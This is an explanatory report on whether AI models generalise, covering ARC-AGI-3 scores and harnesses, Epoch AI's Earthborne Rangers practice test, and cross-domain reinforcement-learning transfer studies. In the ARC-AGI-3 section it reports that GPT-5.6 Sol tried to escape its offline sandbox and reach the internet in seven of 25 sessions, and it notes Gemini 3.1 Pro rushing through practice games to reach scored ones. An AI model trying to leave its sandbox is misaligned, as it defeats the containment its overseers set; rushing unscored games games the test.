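Bhatia's model played long puzzles almost perfectly, but it failed on a board that was one move from the solution. It also failed on a finished board, where it should have stopped at once, and in these cases it gave its first wrong moves a probability above 97%. Only about one in three million random boards can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so its training had included hardly any easy ones. The model learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning or a written chain of thought, so its failures can't show that reasoning-trained models have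 the same weakness. They do show that a model can play long puzzles almost perfectly without having learned a general method.

OMEGA, a 2025 benchmark of computer-generated mathematics problems, distinguishes three ways a new problem can differ from the training problems. Exploratory generalisation means solving harder versions of a familiar type, such as Hanoi with more disks. Compositional generalisation means combining skills the model learned separately. Transformative generalisation means finding a new approach where the familiar one stops working. Open Qwen models trained on suitable problems for each case improved noticeably on harder versions of familiar problems, less on combinations, and hardly at all on problems that required a new approach.

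## Games with unstated rules: ARC-AGI-3

In chess, planning problems and the Tower of Hanoi, a player knows the rules before making the first move. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small video games that don't state their rules or goal, so a model has to work out both by playing. The best models scored about 0.5% when it launched in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November. The models improved a great deal, but part of the rise came from software that stopped discarding their reasoning.

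### How the games work

The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by François Chollet, runs the benchmark. Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of static puzzles. A model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

In the new games, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The controls are at most five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell. Nothing moves between actions, so quick reactions don't help. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones. In the launch version, models received little more instruction than "You are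 playing a game. Your goal is to win."

Ten members of the public tried each game, with the same information as the models, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, and a typical person may well fail several.

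The games fall into three sets, and scores on different sets are not comparable:

| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Demonstration; anyone can play and study them |
| Semi-private | 55 | ARC Prize's verified tests of commercial models |
| Fully private | 55 | The annual competition, whose entries run offline |

The public games are easier. Developers can also tailor a system to them, and the foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying human moves. For that reason, the foundation keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard.

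### How the score works

The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, depends on how many actions a model takes compared with people playing for the first time:

level score = (human baseline ÷ model's actions)²

The baseline is roughly the middle result among the people who finished the level. A cap of 1.15 on the ratio limits the credit for beating it, and an unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, with level 1 having weight 1, level 2 weight 2 and so on. Real games have at least six levels, but a five-level example shows the arithmetic:

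| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Did not finish | 0% | 0 |

The game score is 5.5/15, or about 37%. The overall result is the average across games.

Squaring heavily penalises slow play. A model that finished every level in four times the baseline would score about 6%, so a single-digit score doesn't necessarily mean that a model couldn't solve the games. The baseline is also demanding, since it leaves out everyone who failed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

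Only actions that change the game count towards the score, so a model can reason, use tools and run programs between moves for any length of time without being penalised. The score also covers only a first encounter with each game, so it doesn't measure whether a model improves over repeated plays.

### From 0.5% to 100%

These are scores on the semi-private games:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
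|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines the two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize introduced these labels after the launch, and the July scores come from its official harness at the time.

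The standard-harness scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results the foundation announced on 4 December. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results* list, which does not name the harness, but the figure is too high to have come from the standard one.

Many models have remained weak. On the same list, Grok 4.7 scored 10.1% in September and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.8% in October. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 in November but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. The ability to infer a rule from given examples is evidently not enough when a model has to choose its own experiments and keep track of the results.

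The competition has its own ranking, and entries must run without internet access on limited hardware, which rules out the commercial models. Faisal reports that the company Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest with 72.56% and that the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. That leaderboard is separate from the 25 public games. The system ran an open model on a single graphics card for nine hours. The model tested its guesses about each game in short bursts of actions, then saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files.

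### Two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol had settled open problems in mathematics before it scored 7.8% on these games. OpenAI investigated the low score and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to interpret the game from scratch each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is room for about 42 grids of 4,096 cells each. One level in a public game takes people about 50 actions, so the model could lose the record of how the level began before reaching the end.

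OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and replacing deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises old history. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares that 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. These scores aren't comparable because the first is for the public games and the second is for the harder semi-private ones. The article also reports that Chollet, in reply, rejected harnesses custom-made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer, provided that labs report the settings and the cost. The Provider Adapter follows that principle.

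The largest clean comparison is for GPT-6 Astra, because ARC Prize ran both harnesses itself on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the standard-harness score rose with reasoning effort, from 38.6% at medium to 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, the score was between 98.4% and 99.9% at each of those settings. More thinking per move seems to have partly made up for the lost reasoning. The maximum-effort runs also cost less with the adapter, at $17,332 against $26,098.

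Without the adapter, Gemini 4 Argon loses 48 points, GPT-6.2 Astra 30 and Claude Fable 5.2 about 16. The Standard harness therefore partly measures how well a model writes notes for its own later use. That skill matters in long tasks, but it is different from working out a game.

### Writing the game as a program

Other developers let models write and run code. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such harness, called Schema. The model first decides which objects and properties in the grid matter. It then writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and uses the program to plan its moves.

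Suppose the model presses the up key and a blue square moves up one cell. The model writes this as a rule in a program. Later the square sits below a grey cell, and pressing up does nothing. The program had predicted that the square would move, so the model adds a rule that grey cells block the way. Once the program reproduces every grid seen so far, the model can search it for a route to its best guess at the goal. If the search tries 5,000 simulated moves and finds a route of 12, only those 12 count towards the score.

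Schema scored about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize has not verified either score. When a game scored below 80, the harness reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which raised both scores. For example, a system that scores 100 on half its attempts at a game and 60 on the other half would average 80 with one attempt and 90 with the rerun.

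The developer Jeremy Berman used a much plainer set-up, reported in *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Claude Opus 5 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary programming tool, with one command for taking an action and a log of what had happened. Berman's prompt did not mention writing programs, but the model wrote 269 of them, totalling almost 12,700 lines. It wrote code to read the grid in all 25 games, search functions in 23 and working simulators in nine. It finished 24 of the games and scored 96.2%, for a total of $540. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.7% in the same set-up and took about three times as many actions. In seven of its 25 sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol also tried to escape the offline sandbox and reach the internet.

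A model can play these games without an explicit program of the rules. NVIDIA connected Claude Opus 5 to AVO, an agent system it had developed to speed up code on graphics chips. AVO keeps a lasting memory of earlier results, and a supervising component redirects the agent when it stalls. The model received each grid as text and interacted with the games directly. It finished all 183 public levels in 6,624 actions and scored 100%. NVIDIA cautions against attributing the gap between this result and Opus 5's official 30% to AVO, since the reasoning settings and test conditions also differed. The two results also came from different sets of games.

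| Software around the model (public games) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness, July 2026 | 13.3% | – |
| OpenAI's two settings | 38.3% | – |
| Berman's coding set-up | 73.7% | 96.2% (Opus 5) |
| Schema, with reruns | 95.35% | about 99% (Opus 4.8 and Fable 5) |
| AVO | – | 100% (Opus 5) |

### Missing ability or poor elicitation

GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the same 25 games rose from 13% to 95% without any change to its parameters. Even after generous allowance for reruns, different reasoning settings and developers' knowledge of the public games, most of its weakness there came from a failure to elicit abilities it already had.

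That can't be the full explanation for the models of early 2026. The foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but it scored 0% on another with and without the harness. Neither game was among the three that the researchers had worked with, so the example shows uneven transfer, though the foundation takes it as proof that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games.

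In a study by researchers at Amazon, TU Dresden and Universität Hannover, language models revised harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, and the revised versions did better on the games used for development. On games held out of development, the average gain was 2.8 points, with a 95% interval of −1.4 to 7.4 (EconoTimes, *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games*, 2026). When a harness is developed on the public games, a high score on those games probably overstates how well the same system would do on others. This may be less of a problem with simple harnesses. Tufa Labs found that hand-crafted tools hurt its model and that the model did better when it improvised, as ARC Prize (2026) noted when it gave the team a mid-year award.

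The semi-private scores suggest that the models themselves improved a lot. Between July and September, OpenAI's best result without the adapter rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, and the adapter then added 37 points. This division between model and adapter is rough, because preserved reasoning helps a model more if it reasons better.

### Transfer from code, or a way around the test?

Berman's result looks like transfer from training on code. The games were unfamiliar, the tool was general, and the model wrote simulators without being prompted to. As with scheduling, code let the model hand over the long, error-prone bookkeeping to a program that doesn't make such mistakes.

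The benchmark counts only actions. Human testers had to imagine the consequences of their moves, while a model with a simulator can try thousands without adding to its count. A high score may therefore reflect fast computation more than an efficient grasp of a new game. But the simulator's accuracy depends on its rules, which the model has to discover by taking real actions that do count. The model also has to guess the goal before the simulator gives it an advantage in planning.

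The newest models also didn't need to run code. ARC Prize's policy is to give models no tools, although it can't see what a company runs behind its own interface. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% under that policy. In its reasoning, it wrote the game mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. This is close to what models do in Python under Schema, and it resembles how someone trained in maths and code would work.

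As with chess, outsiders can't tell whether the habit came from there. A company could generate thousands of similar games, score them automatically and train a model on them. Hiding the semi-private games prevents models from memorising them, but it doesn't prevent training on similar ones. The foundation suspects that something similar happened with its earlier tests. In one check, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the numbering of colours in ARC-AGI puzzles, although the prompt didn't mention it. Companies also had months to prepare for ARC-AGI-3, because three of its games had been public since July 2025.

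ARC Prize wants its official score to measure how a system copes with problems that nobody prepared it for. It objects to special harnesses because they contain human insight into the benchmark. According to The Decoder's report on the launch, Chollet argues that a truly general AI shouldn't need such guidance when ordinary people manage without it. ARC Prize does list unverified harness results on a separate community leaderboard, and it expects the best general ideas to end up in commercial models, as chain-of-thought prompting did.

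OpenAI and NVIDIA object that nobody uses a model without surrounding software. OpenAI trains and deploys its models to keep their reasoning, so a test that deletes it measures a system no customer has. The objection is persuasive for memory, which the human testers also had. It is weaker for Schema, because its human-designed procedure of identifying objects, inferring rules and planning supplies much of what the benchmark was meant to test. Berman's set-up is closer to the kind of general tool that Chollet accepts, but it has only been run on the public games.

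## An obscure board game played repeatedly: Earthborne Rangers

Epoch AI has models play the board game Earthborne Rangers ten times to test whether they improve with practice, whereas ARC-AGI-3 scores only a first encounter with each game. In July 2026 Epoch found almost no sign of learning, but the newest models now improve with practice almost as much as people do.

### The game and the test

In Earthborne Rangers, a player explores a wilderness, deals with its creatures and obstacles, and completes missions over a series of in-game days. According to the test's documentation, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the researchers chose the game partly because it is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised it. The game also consists almost entirely of cards, so poor vision or spatial reasoning can't explain much of a model's weakness. The test covers only the first five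 days of a campaign that can last 25, but an experienced person needs two to four hours to play them and may need dozens of playthroughs to master the game.

In the standard test, a model plays these five days ten times in a row. The first eight playthroughs are for learning, and the score is the better of the last two. There are 21 objectives, a mix of missions, rewards and notable events, and the model has to discover what they are. It starts with a condensed rulebook and can look up any card, view the map and consult the full rules.

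A run is far too long to fit in a model's context, so the system condenses the history into a summary whenever it reaches 250,000 tokens, which happens several times in every playthrough. A model can also write notes in files, which are its only reliable way to carry a particular fact from one playthrough to the next.

### What went wrong in July

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports the first results. At that stage, models played the game 10 or 30 times, and only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted toward their scores. Over 30 playthroughs, the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives that one experienced human player achieved. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started higher.

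The models' main tactical problem was fatigue, the game's version of damage. Each point of fatigue removes a card from the top of the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The deck is therefore the player's health, remaining time and supply of useful cards. If a creature causes two points of fatigue every round, neutralising it early with one card saves two cards in each later round. A player who heads for an objective instead loses much of the day.

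| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

These figures fit a simple formula, in which a player with 24 cards also uses up one card per round:

rounds per day = 24 ÷ (1 + fatigue per round)

Over five days, the expert got about 75 rounds and the models about 39. With about half as many rounds, the models could hardly reach the expert's score, and they did not reduce their fatigue as they played more.

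The models also made poor use of the chance to experiment. Before each playthrough, a player builds a deck by choosing one of four backgrounds, one of four specialties and one of two roles, which gives 32 basic types. The researchers estimate that the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. Every model used the same type in at least half of its practice playthroughs, and at least one never tried another. Newer models did not experiment more, since GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8. In one long run, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended practice playthroughs 21 to 24 as quickly as it could to reach the ones that counted.

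The researchers then gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. Models completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives but remained far behind the expert, which suggests that they had trouble applying good advice as well as discovering it. The researchers later wrote a fuller guide, with a recommended deck and explicit steps to follow, which had a larger effect. Evidently the models could carry out a good plan better than their results with the first guide suggested, provided that the steps were explicit.

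In a few informal experiments, the researchers also let models run programs or use the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, but saw no significant improvement. Earthborne Rangers has far more rules than the ARC-AGI-3 games, spread over many cards, and is probably much harder to simulate in a program.

### Human players and one powerful card

The expert's score in July came from one person's recollection of a recent game, so Epoch AI tested a group of people between 15 July and 15 August. The researchers recruited 15 people from their personal and professional networks, and two dropped out early, leaving 13. Participants used a text interface built on the same game engine as the models' and received almost exactly the same information. They earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus a bonus of 25% for completing 10 objectives, which the researchers called "better than AI", or 50% for completing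 15. The best participant completed all 21.

Some participants already knew the game, and friends of people who work on AI benchmarks may not be representative, so the group's median is not a typical beginner's score. In July, the researchers had guessed that most newcomers would complete between 0 and 8 objectives on a first attempt.

Then in September GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, according to *Benjamin Ou*, an Epoch AI staff page that summarises the researcher's reports. It did so with one card that lets a player avoid most of the difficulty of managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. Earlier models had played the card without identifying how much it could do. The best human participant had also relied on it.

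On 22 September the researchers removed the card from the game and from all the reference material. They wanted to measure learning across the whole game, not "whether a model can figure out 'one weird trick'". They reran several other leading models without the card, and the scores changed little because none of these models had exploited it.

The ban makes sense for a test of broad skill, but it removes evidence that Astra was good at something the July models had done badly. Finding a strong card that others have overlooked is a large part of becoming good at a card game. It is less clear whether Astra learned this from practice, because it could read the cards from the start and may have seen this one's potential from its text.

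Since Astra's release, frontier models have on average done better than the median human participant and have occasionally matched the best one. The people played while the card was still legal, so the comparison slightly disadvantages models that play without it.

### Separating learning from skill

A high score could mean that a model learned during its practice games or that it was already good when it sat down. In late July the researchers introduced a learning score to separate the two:

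learning score = best of the last two playthroughs in a run of ten − best of two playthroughs in a separate run of two

In the short run, the model is told that it has no time to practise and must score as high as it can immediately. Suppose model A completes 14 objectives in both runs, while model B completes 5 in the short run and 9 in the long one. A is the better player, but its learning score is 0 and B's is 4. If both played another unfamiliar game, B would have more to gain from a few days of practice.

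Taking the best of two playthroughs for both the early and late scores matters because luck affects every playthrough. Suppose a player never improves and completes either 6 or 10 objectives, with equal probability. The player averages 8 in a single playthrough, but the better of two averages 9, because both end at 6 only a quarter of the time. Comparing the best of the last two with a single early playthrough would, on average, make the player appear to have improved by one objective.

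The learning score matters more than the raw score because many things other than learning can raise the raw score. A company might have trained its model on similar card games, or the test might have become easier. In July, the researchers replaced the average of the final playthroughs with the best of two. In August, they told models more clearly that they had to find the objectives themselves, and fixed a bug in the game engine. Most such changes affect the short and long runs alike, so much of their effect cancels out in the learning score, which is the difference between the two. Learning also matters beyond games. Epoch AI points out that a model that learns on the job could acquire dangerous abilities after its release, which testing beforehand would miss.

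However, a model that completes all 21 objectives in the short run gets a learning score of 0, no matter how well it can learn. Astra came close to doing this when the powerful card was still in the game, which is another argument for the ban.

The researchers calculate learning scores differently for people because a person can't start again without remembering the game. They subtract a person's best score in the first two playthroughs from their best score in the two that count. Participants knew that their first games wouldn't count, so they may have tried less hard in them, which would make their improvement look larger. However, the researchers read the records of play and found that participants made an earnest effort from the beginning.

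When the researchers first calculated learning scores, the models' results were indistinguishable from zero or negative, which would mean that practice did not help them or made them worse. By October, Epoch AI reported a gain of 5 objectives for Claude Opus 5.5 in one experimental setting and gains of 2 to 3 for other frontier models. Most recently, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reported that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result for Opus 5.5, unless that came from a setting other than the standard one. The researchers also run versions where the card is legal, and others where a lead model can delegate games to up to four copies playing at once.

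### Does the test give models a fair chance to learn?

Generality Labs, which also audited the chess puzzles, reviewed the first version of the test at the end of July. It called the game "extremely well constructed" as a benchmark but concluded that the test draws out less learning than models are capable of. A model can learn in the test only through its notes and the summaries of its earlier play. The auditors found that models often filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy and left contradictions uncorrected.

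They suggested making models reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before each summary and timing the summaries to fall between games. They also wanted every model to use the same summarising method and to have many more playthroughs. The researchers declined most of this because they thought keeping good notes and coping with lost context were abilities worth measuring, and that a customer would normally use the summarising method the model's company provides. They did try 18 playthroughs, but dropped them in September because the extra games were expensive and had little effect. They had already introduced the short run to partly address another suggestion, to test models without notes or summaries.

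Experiments with the timing of summaries support the auditors. The researchers compared a limit of 250,000 tokens with one near 90% of each model's maximum:

| Model | Effect of the lower limit, percentage points | In objectives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 | −2.5 |

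GPT-5.5 did better with a lower limit on how much of its history it could see, and Fable 5 did much worse. For these two models, changing the limit shifted performance by as much as most frontier models gained from eight extra playthroughs in October. The researchers now use the lower limit for all models except the Fable series.

The researchers accept that the test probably doesn't measure the most that models could learn, and prefer to see how models perform "out of the box". That is a reasonable choice, but it means the zero scores in July show only that those models did not teach themselves the game with ordinary software around them, not whether they could have done so with better support. The later gains can't be due to special help with note-taking, because the researchers had chosen not to add any.

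### Testing the July explanation

In July, Epoch AI interpreted its findings as evidence that AI systems "remain fairly limited by their training distributions", meaning the kinds of material companies trained them on. It suggested that focused training could probably improve play at Earthborne Rangers and similar games, but that companies hadn't made this a priority.

Within about three months, the leading models went from well below the human expert to above the median participant. This could still fit the explanation if companies had started to train on such games. Chen found equally rapid progress at Slay the Spire, another deck-building card game, and one change in training could have helped with both. But Slay the Spire, unlike Earthborne Rangers, is popular and has plenty of written advice. Progress at both in the same few months could equally have come from models getting better at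 long tasks in general.

The learning scores are harder to reconcile with a narrow version of the explanation, in which a company trained a model on Earthborne Rangers itself. Such a model should already do well in the short run, and ten playthroughs should add little. Instead, practice began to help on a game that the researchers had picked for its obscurity. The July report's conclusion that repeated play helps very little on unfamiliar games was true of the models it tested, but it no longer holds for the best ones.

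Training on other tasks could still transfer to Earthborne Rangers in a broader sense. Learning from experience involves habits such as recording what worked, correcting old notes and trying a different deck, and a company could train a model in these habits on any long task with a score. A model trained this way would improve at Earthborne Rangers without having seen it before.

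## Training on one domain and testing on others

No one knows whether practice on other long tasks explains the gains at Earthborne Rangers, but researchers have measured transfer directly in open models, whose parameters anyone can download. They train a model on one domain, test it on others and compare its scores with the base model's. In these experiments, training on maths alone barely improves scores on logic puzzles, while training on a few thousand puzzles improves them a great deal. Some of the apparent transfer comes from models learning to present their answers in the form the checker expects.

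### Six domains, one at a time

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, collected GURU, a set of 92,000 problems with automatic checkers. The maths and code problems come largely from competitions, and the science problems come from the web. The logic problems include zebra puzzles, where clues determine which person lives in which house, and puzzles that involve ordering up to 50 objects. In the simulation problems, a model predicts what a short program does without running it, and in the tabular problems it answers questions about data in tables.

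The researchers drew 3,000 problems from each domain and applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters, on one domain at a time. They also trained it on all 18,000 problems together. These are the gains over the base model, in percentage points, with the tested domain across the top:

| Training problems | Maths | Code | Science | Logic | Simulation | Tabular |
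|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 17.0 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Code | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Science | 16.5 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Logic | 5.8 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Simulation | 13.4 | 5.8 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| Tabular | 11.5 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 23.2 |
| All six | 19.5 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 23.7 | 7.5 | 21.7 |

Maths training raised logic scores by 1.5 points, while logic training raised them by 25.4. The base model scored 4.1% on the zebra puzzles, and training on maths, code, science or tables did not change that score. Logic training raised it to 42.2%. Training on all six kinds of problem together kept nearly all of the gains from training on each separately, so they hardly interfered with each other.

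Maths scores, by contrast, rose whichever domain the model was trained on. Science problems helped almost as much as maths problems. The researchers suggest that the base model's pretraining had already covered much maths, code and science, so almost any reinforcement learning brought out those abilities, whereas the model had to learn logic, simulation and table-reading during reinforcement learning itself. They did not measure how much of each domain the pretraining text contained, so this remains a hypothesis.

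*What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where several of the researchers work, describes maths, code and science as a cluster of skills that reinforce one another. The table doesn't fit that description well, because code gained more from training on logic, simulation and tabular tasks than from training on maths or science.

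The smallest numbers in the table mean little because each test had at most 200 questions. The 1.5-point gain in simulation after maths training, for example, is about three more correct answers. The large gains are far bigger than that, and a second study found the same pattern. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 problems from one domain at a time. Maths training raised its score on a logic test from 21% to 30%, while logic training raised it from 21% to 98%. On a set of 36 kinds of puzzle, maths training raised the score by 4 points and puzzle training raised it by 27. Training on any of the four domains raised the maths score by 18 to 26 points.

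The order of training also mattered. A model trained on science and then maths scored 25% on science questions, compared with 38% for one trained on science alone. A model trained on maths and then science scored 41%. Later training can therefore undo some earlier gains, unless trainers mix the domains.

The difficulty of the maths problems also affects transfer. The GURU researchers found that a model trained on a harder selection of maths problems did better on contest maths than one trained on the full range, but worse on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. It scored 73.1% on HumanEval, about the same as the base model, while the model trained on the full range scored 82.3%.

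### Gains that come from format

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, started from the same 7-billion-parameter base model and concluded that maths training helps with puzzles but hurts code. These are average scores over the tests in each domain:

| Training problems | Maths | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.5% | 67.5% | 9.1% |
| Maths | 47.5% | 64.2% | 22.4% |
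| Code | 19.2% | 74.0% | 22.6% |
| Puzzles | 29.5% | 71.4% | 62.0% |
| Maths and puzzles | 49.7% | 44.9% | 49.8% |

The puzzle score combines zebra puzzles with knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out which speakers always lie. Most of the apparent transfer from maths came from the zebra puzzles, on which the base model scored 0.3% before training, 18% after maths training and 31% after code training. But the instruct version of the same model, which its developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, scored 31.5% without any of this training, and maths training lowered that score slightly. The base model therefore probably failed because it didn't give its answers in the required form, and almost any training corrected that.

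The knights-and-knaves results look more like real transfer. Maths training raised the base model's score from 18% to 26% and the instruct model's from 10% to 27%. Training on the puzzles themselves raised the scores much further, to 94% for the base model and 99% for the instruct model.

The harm to code is also uncertain. Training on contest maths alone raised the base model's HumanEval score from 70% to 82% but cut its score on MBPP, another test of short Python functions, from 65% to 39%. The two tests are so similar that a change in coding ability is unlikely to explain both results. A likely cause is the prompt template, the fixed wording around each question. Li and colleagues gave a model trained on knights-and-knaves puzzles the same MBPP problems in three templates, and it scored 3%, 52% and 64%. The instruct model lost only 2 to 7 points in code after maths training.

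In the puzzle experiments, the results also depended heavily on the reward. On a harder set of logic-grid puzzles, the model almost never filled in every cell correctly, and training collapsed when only a perfect grid earned a reward. Rewarding the fraction of correct cells prevented the collapse. On the easier knights-and-knaves puzzles, the all-or-nothing reward worked best.

Learning the answer format can look like transfer. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes models trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements and then tested on 500 general maths problems. The base model scored 13%, largely because it did not follow the answer template. Supervised fine-tuning taught it the template and brought the score to 55%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 65%. Comparing only the first and last scores would overstate the transfer, because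 reinforcement learning added only 10 of the 52 points gained.

### The Transferability Index

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tried to express transfer as a single number. They first surveyed more than 20 open reasoning models on maths, on other reasoning tasks such as code, science and planning, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage. For each test, they computed

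relative gain = (score after training − base score) ÷ base score

and averaged the gains within each group of tests. The index compares the averages:

Transferability Index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) ÷ (average relative gain on maths tests)

An index of 100 means the model improved as much elsewhere, in relative terms, as it did in maths. A negative index means it got worse elsewhere while improving in maths.

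Of the 15 models with detailed results, all nine trained by supervised fine-tuning got worse on tasks that need little reasoning, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning improved. The two methods were much closer on other reasoning tasks. DAPO-Qwen-32B, trained by reinforcement learning, had an index of 15.8, and the three supervised models of the same size had 13.4, 16.0 and 16.8. The survey can't isolate the effect of the training method, because the models also differed in their training data.

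Huan and colleagues therefore trained one base model, Qwen3-14B, in different ways on the same 47,000 maths problems. For reinforcement learning, the reward depended only on the final answer. For supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated correct solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, written either with a long chain of thought or without one. The table shows the results for reinforcement learning and for imitation of the long solutions:

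| Test | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Relative gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest maths) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 | 328% |
| AIME 2025 (contest maths) | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 | 309% |
| MATH500 (school contest maths) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 | 45% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 | 21% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 35% |
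| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 | 37% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 | 511% |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 | 7% |

For the model trained with reinforcement learning, the average relative gain is 176% on the four maths tests and 148% on the other four. That makes the index 148/176, or about 84, but the paper reports 79.6. The paper also gives the model's average score on the four non-maths tests as 60.0, but the individual scores average 51.0.

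More importantly, nearly all of the 148% comes from ACPBench. Dividing by a low base score turns a moderate gain into an enormous one. A rise from 10% to 60% counts as a 500% gain, while a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 20%. Leaving ACPBench out changes the picture:

| Training on maths | Printed index | Recomputed | Without ACPBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 79.6 | 83.9 | 15.0 |
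| Imitating long solutions | 68.6 | 85.7 | −0.5 |
| Imitating short solutions | 741.5 | 741.5 | −24.9 |

The formula reproduces the printed 741.5 exactly and the printed indices for the tasks that need little reasoning to within rounding, so the two mismatches are probably slips. The printed 68.6 is the same as that model's ACPBench score. The index of 741.5 also shows a weakness of the measure, because that model hardly improved in maths and the formula therefore divides by a number close to zero.

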